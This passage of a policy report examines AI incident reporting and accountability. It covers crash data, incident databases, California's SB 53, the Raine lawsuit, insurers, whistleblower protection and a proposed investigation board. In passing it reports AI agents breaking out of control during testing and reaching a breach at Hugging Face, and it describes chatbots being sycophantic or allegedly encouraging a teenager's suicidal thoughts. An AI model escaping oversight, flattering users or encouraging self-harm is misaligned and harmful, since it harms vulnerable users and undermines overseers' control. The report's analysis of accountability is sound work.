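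Researchers could conclude more from crash reports when a company also supplied its mileage. Waymo's researchers combined its crash reports with 7.1 million miles of driverless travel. They found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.78 for human drivers in the same areas. The result depends on the company's mileage figures and on the estimate for human drivers, but outsiders could check the crashes against a public record.

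The reports also helped NHTSA find a fault that Waymo then fixed. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating the company after learning of 22 incidents, some of them collisions with gates and chains. Waymo updated its software and formally recalled 1,212 vehicles the following year. This supports the second claim, though the public record does not show how many injuries the update prevented.

California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report their crashes and mileage, which lets researchers check what a database built from news stories misses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's collision reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database recorded no more than four incidents a month. The monthly counts had a correlation of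 only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", as health agencies do in an epidemic. The phases based on the database matched those based on the state's reports in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Some mismatch is reasonable, since the state counts minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. But a regulator relying on the database's counts would have learned almost nothing about when collisions were rising.

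From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than greater danger. But the decline was small enough to be due to chance, so the data do not establish that the vehicles became safer.

### What the AI incident databases count

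By October 2025 the AI Incident Database contained 1,200 incidents, more than twice as many as in September 2023. That increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI, more press coverage or more volunteers. Counts from the other two main trackers are hard to interpret for similar reasons.

| Source | Where its entries come from | What distorts the count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly of news stories, which editors review | News coverage, and the interests of a few frequent contributors |
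| OECD monitor | News stories that software collects and sorts | News coverage, and mistakes in sorting |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database, which a language model sorts by cause and harm | The database's own biases, and mistakes in sorting |

The MIT tracker uses the database's incidents, so a rise in both does not independently confirm that harm is rising. The OECD monitor collects its own stories, but they often cover the same events.

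Editors reduce one kind of duplication by grouping reports of the same event. The database had 565 reports on automated vehicles, covering only 75 incidents. Recurring faults are harder to count. If a chatbot gives three families the same dangerous insulin advice, that could be one incident or three, so a change in the counting rule could make the same chatbot look three times as dangerous. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such faults among the field's unsolved problems.

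None of the three sources fully records how much people use each AI system, and the rough measures researchers can substitute may be poor. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular software projects. After adjusting for this number, they dated the lasting rise in deepfake incidents to March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. But people can bookmark a project without using it, and many people who make deepfakes use other tools.

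Journalists and officials may overlook these limits. Abraham and colleagues cite a blog post from the AI Incident Database that described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

The databases are more useful for reading about individual cases. Abraham and colleagues could identify from the stories about automated vehicles when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California and when Cruise stopped. They did this themselves rather than asking an independent panel, so it is more a demonstration than a test. But it suggests that an expert who knows where companies operate can learn things from the stories that the monthly totals don't show.

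### From one company's incident to another's repair

For AI, there is good evidence that incident reporting reveals problems. Users exposed ChatGPT's sycophancy, and crash reports revealed that Waymo's cars had trouble with gates and chains. Reporting has also led to repairs in particular cases, including these two, but the FDA's experience shows that receiving many reports does not guarantee repairs.

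It is harder to show that one company's incident led another to fix a fault. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach helped Anthropic discover similar break-ins in its own tests. Anthropic would need to publish how often its models broke out before and after it changed its safeguards to show that the disclosure also made them safer.

In an older case, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, a death that would have been discovered without a reporting system. Uber then suspended its automated driving, and Abraham and colleagues describe a wider retreat across the industry. Stopping tests can prevent crashes while the cars are off the road, but it does not fix the cars.

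The third claim, that incident reporting reduces harm, rests mostly on evidence from other industries. The strongest support comes from workplace press releases, while the effects of breach notices are small and disputed. These results make it plausible that AI incident reporting could reduce harm, but they cannot be used to estimate by how much, because chatbots fail in different ways from workplaces and different people can put pressure on their makers.

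Developers could measure the effect of incident reporting by studying a fault that several chatbots share. Suppose one developer warns four others about the insulin problem. Each would run the same 1,000 questions before and after its repair, then check a random sample of real dosing conversations for unsafe advice and follow up with families who agreed to it. The companies would finish their repairs at different times, so researchers could compare repaired and unrepaired chatbots in the same month, much as they compared states with and without breach laws. If episodes of dangerously low blood sugar per 100,000 dosing conversations fell for each chatbot soon after its repair, the warning probably contributed to the drop.

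## What makes a developer answer for what is reported

An incident report may change nothing if the people who read it have no power over the developer that wrote it. Bovens's definition of accountability requires a range of powers, from questioning the developer to imposing consequences, and most stakeholders have only some of them.

| Stakeholder | What it can demand | What it can impose | A case in which it did |
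|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Reports, documents and testimony | Fines, or the loss of a permit | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 |
| Court | Internal records and sworn testimony | Damages and orders to change a product | A judge made OpenAI hand over staff messages in 2025 |
| Business customer | Whatever the contract promises | The loss of the contract | Chicago dropped ShotSpotter in 2024 |
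| Investor | Disclosure of serious risks | The loss of funding | General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024 |
| Insurer | Answers before it sells a policy | A higher price, or no cover | US insurers began using standard exclusions for generative AI in 2026 |
| Employee | Answers from managers | Publicity, or evidence for the authorities | OpenAI released former staff from non-disparagement agreements in 2024 |
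| Affected person | Personal data and, in some cases, reasons for a decision | Little without a court | Air Canada had to pay a passenger in 2024 |
| Public | Public records | Bad publicity and votes | OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of ChatGPT in 2025 |

### The crash report that left out the dragging

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The driverless car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

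Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first written reports to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. In meetings with officials, employees played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the dragging in the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

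| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, after Cruise admitted filing a false report |

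The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum next to the more than $10 billion GM had put into Cruise. Losing the permits did much more damage. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the incomplete reports were at most part of the reason.

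California could stop Cruise's cars immediately because they needed a permit. No state issues permits for chatbots, so a state that wants to stop one usually has to persuade a judge.

### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anyone can accuse a company of breaking this rule, but only the state's attorney general can seek a fine.

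The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has tested this arrangement twice. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

The September complaint is simpler. In May, OpenAI published a framework promising to assess each new model for four dangers and assign it a risk tier from one to three for each: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

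OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had demonstrated in July at Hugging Face.

On the facts Forlini reports, the Midas Project has the better argument, because an assessment under one document does not fulfil a promise to assign tiers under another. OpenAI could still argue that it assigned the tiers and did not have to publish them. If a court counted each missing tier separately, three releases with four missing tiers each would make 12 violations, with a maximum penalty of $12 million. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which leave them with fewer commitments they could be penalized for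 breaking.

No fine under SB 53 appears to have been made public as of early December 2026. Official action against OpenAI has instead focused on the Hugging Face breach. On 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) told the company in a letter that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

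California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the investigation. OpenAI allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the state, the company did admit losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number the public learned from the lawsuit rather than from an incident report.

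The complaint's cover page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The older laws may be more powerful here. A nuisance ruling can force a company to remove a danger, and the unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion, though a judge would be unlikely to impose that much.

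Other states are also relying on older laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, and that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. The Florida Attorney General's Office wants a court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

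### What Raine v. OpenAI has brought out

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. No AI law required OpenAI to report his death, and SB 53 would not have covered it either. His parents found the conversations on his devices and sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. The *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, states that OpenAI's role would otherwise have "remained hidden forever".

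They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet the software scored the last photograph he sent at 0% for self-harm risk, although it showed that he was in immediate danger. If this account is right, the rise in flags should have prompted someone to act before then.

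The lawyers also used the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI had published voluntarily. It included new test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. On questions about self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when each test was a single prompt but 73.5% in longer conversations. The longer tests may also have been harder in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. Most readers of a system card would pass over these numbers, but the family's lawyers had a reason to look for them and could ask about them in court.

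OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he had described suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it. Both sides are counting messages in the same conversations, which a court can read in full. The court can also ask what OpenAI's employees knew.

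Courts obtain such evidence through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records. These can include internal messages that an incident form would never cover. In a copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce Slack messages and emails about its deletion of data from a library of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The judge rejected most of the company's claims that the messages were confidential legal advice.

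But discovery is slow. In an order of 3 February, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined *Raine* with 11 similar cases for joint handling. OpenAI supported the plan and Adam's father opposed it. Until a new judge took over, the order paused all 12 cases and barred motions to force the release of records.

By 1 December the joint proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

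Some lawsuits end before the public learns much. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' cases over chatbot harm without disclosing the terms. A settlement can compensate a family but leave other parents, regulators and rival developers without the records.

### Customers, investors and insurers

Organizations that buy a system can act faster than courts if they have good information. ShotSpotter uses microphones and software to detect gunfire. In 2021, Chicago's inspector general found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of its alerts. The company objected that this did not measure accuracy, since a shooter may be gone before police arrive. Brandon Johnson campaigned for mayor on ending the city's contract, won, and let the service stop in 2024.

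A pharmacy chain's contract could similarly require its chatbot's developer to disclose incidents and share test data, and let the chain cancel if unsafe answers about insulin exceed an agreed rate.

Investors care about incidents that threaten revenue, so they may overlook serious harm to a few people. Insurers have a more direct interest because they pay for the harm. They can ask about past incidents and charge careless companies more, but they can also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

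Insurance is least useful for catastrophes. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If no insurer will cover the risk, none will inspect the company's safeguards or reward it for improving them.

### Whom SB 53 protects when they speak up

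Employees often know about an incident before outsiders do, but they can lose their jobs for revealing it. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign. Within about a week, OpenAI began releasing former employees from the agreements.

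SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

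But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. A contractor who tests models for dangerous answers would probably not qualify. Neither would an engineer in the advertising department who overhears that managers are hiding an escaped agent.

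California's general whistleblower law already protects employees in any department who report illegal conduct to the government, so "illusion" is too strong. The engineer could rely on that law if hiding the escape was illegal. The gap is in protection for people who report dangers that break no law. A safety researcher who warns the state about the insulin fault may have no protection under either the general law or SB 53, because selling the chatbot may be legal and the fault is not catastrophic. Extending SB 53 to contractors and to any serious risk of death would close much of that gap.

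### Who takes responsibility after harm

People harmed by an AI system may not know which company to confront. Jake Moffatt bought full-price Air Canada tickets after a death in his family because the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. Moffatt's claim was against the airline that deployed the chatbot, so the software's developer did not have to explain anything.

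*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, 2025) looked for patterns in how companies and others respond to AI harm. It covered 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database, focusing on cases where the database recorded a later public response. Identifying a responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended heavily on who built the system, who was harmed and how badly.

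These findings fit the Moffatt and Raine cases, but the database relies on news coverage, so it misses companies that quietly apologised or paid. The study is therefore better evidence of how companies respond publicly than of how often victims get redress. Richards accepts that the database has fallen short of its original aim of preventing repeated failures, but argues that it is still valuable as a record of how institutions react.

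Nonprofits can act for people whose claims are too small to bring alone. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups sued five developers in California, asking for a court order rather than damages. The groups may struggle to get a ruling on the developers' conduct because California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they themselves lost money or property.

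### An investigation board for AI

Establishing who is to blame in a lawsuit may not show how to prevent the next incident. Dixon and Frase therefore proposed an independent board to investigate the worst AI incidents. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It argues that the voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

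The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and selected accidents on roads, railways and water. It can inspect wreckage, obtain records and subpoena witnesses. It is independent of the Department of Transportation, so it can criticise the department's regulators. It cannot fine anyone or order a repair, but the department must respond to its recommendations within 90 days. Lawyers cannot use the board's reports as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can use facts its investigators gathered.

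The NTSB has already investigated a death involving AI. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software did not recognise her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight.

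Other institutions dealt with compensation and punishment. Herzberg's family reached a settlement with Uber within two weeks. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB did not have to wait for any of this or decide how much anyone should pay.

A board for AI would need several things from developers:

- the exact model involved, with its instructions, filters and tools, in a form that still runs
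- complete logs that the model could not have altered
- enough computing power to repeat the event many times, since a single rerun might go differently
- interviews with the staff who designed the test or saw the warnings
- records of earlier incidents and near misses of the same kind

A developer that deletes a model after an incident destroys evidence investigators would need. Even if the developer keeps the model, copies of the most capable models are dangerous to move, so investigators would probably have to work on the developer's premises. They would also depend on its engineers to explain the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also depends on the companies it investigates for technical knowledge. It lets manufacturers' technical staff join its investigations but excludes lawyers, insurers and people claiming damages. This gives the board expertise, but it also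 gives manufacturers early access to the investigation, which victims do not get.

The NTSB's timetable would be harder for an AI board to copy, because the NTSB took 20 months to finish its Uber investigation. At OpenAI's recent rate of about one new model every two months, the company would release around ten models in that time. An AI board would need to issue urgent recommendations within weeks, as the NTSB sometimes does, and publish the full explanation later. GovAI's proposal would also require developers to plan how to fix failures and have someone check that they did. If the board is not to punish developers itself, a regulator would have to enforce those plans.

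### Learning without blame, and redress for victims

Engineers may speak more candidly to investigators who cannot punish them, while families often want a finding of fault because they need compensation or want the company to admit what it did. A country can allow for both candid investigations and findings of fault, but it has to decide who gets which information.

A 2005 federal law does this for US hospitals by protecting their analysis of mistakes but not the underlying facts. If a hospital sends its analysis to a patient safety organisation, an injured patient usually cannot use it in court, but can still get the medical record and sue. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the medical record would be the conversation, the model version and the moderation flags. If Congress or a state also protected those, cases like *Raine* would become almost impossible to prove.

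The US also separates reporting from compensation for vaccine injuries. Anyone in the country can report a suspected reaction to a public database. A separate federal programme compensates people for certain injuries without making them prove that a manufacturer was at fault. A vaccine tax funds the programme, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against.

A similar fund for chatbot injuries could help the family in the insulin case quickly, since the logs and hospital records would probably connect the dose to the injury. It would work less well for *Raine*, where the dispute is largely about causation. If every company paid the same levy, the fund could also weaken developers' incentive to be careful. US workers' compensation reduces that problem by charging many employers more when their workers claim more often. An AI fund could do the same, but developers would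 then save money by discouraging claims, so the fund would need to take claims directly from families.

Regulators can also encourage candour while punishing companies that hide what happened. NHTSA and the Justice Department penalised Cruise for what it left out of its reports, and the pedestrian pursued her own injury claim. Regulators could similarly protect AI developers that give a prompt and complete account and heavily penalise those that give a false one. For large developers, the penalties would have to be far higher than SB 53's $1 million, because a company that expects a full report to cost it $100 million in lawsuits would otherwise save money by lying.
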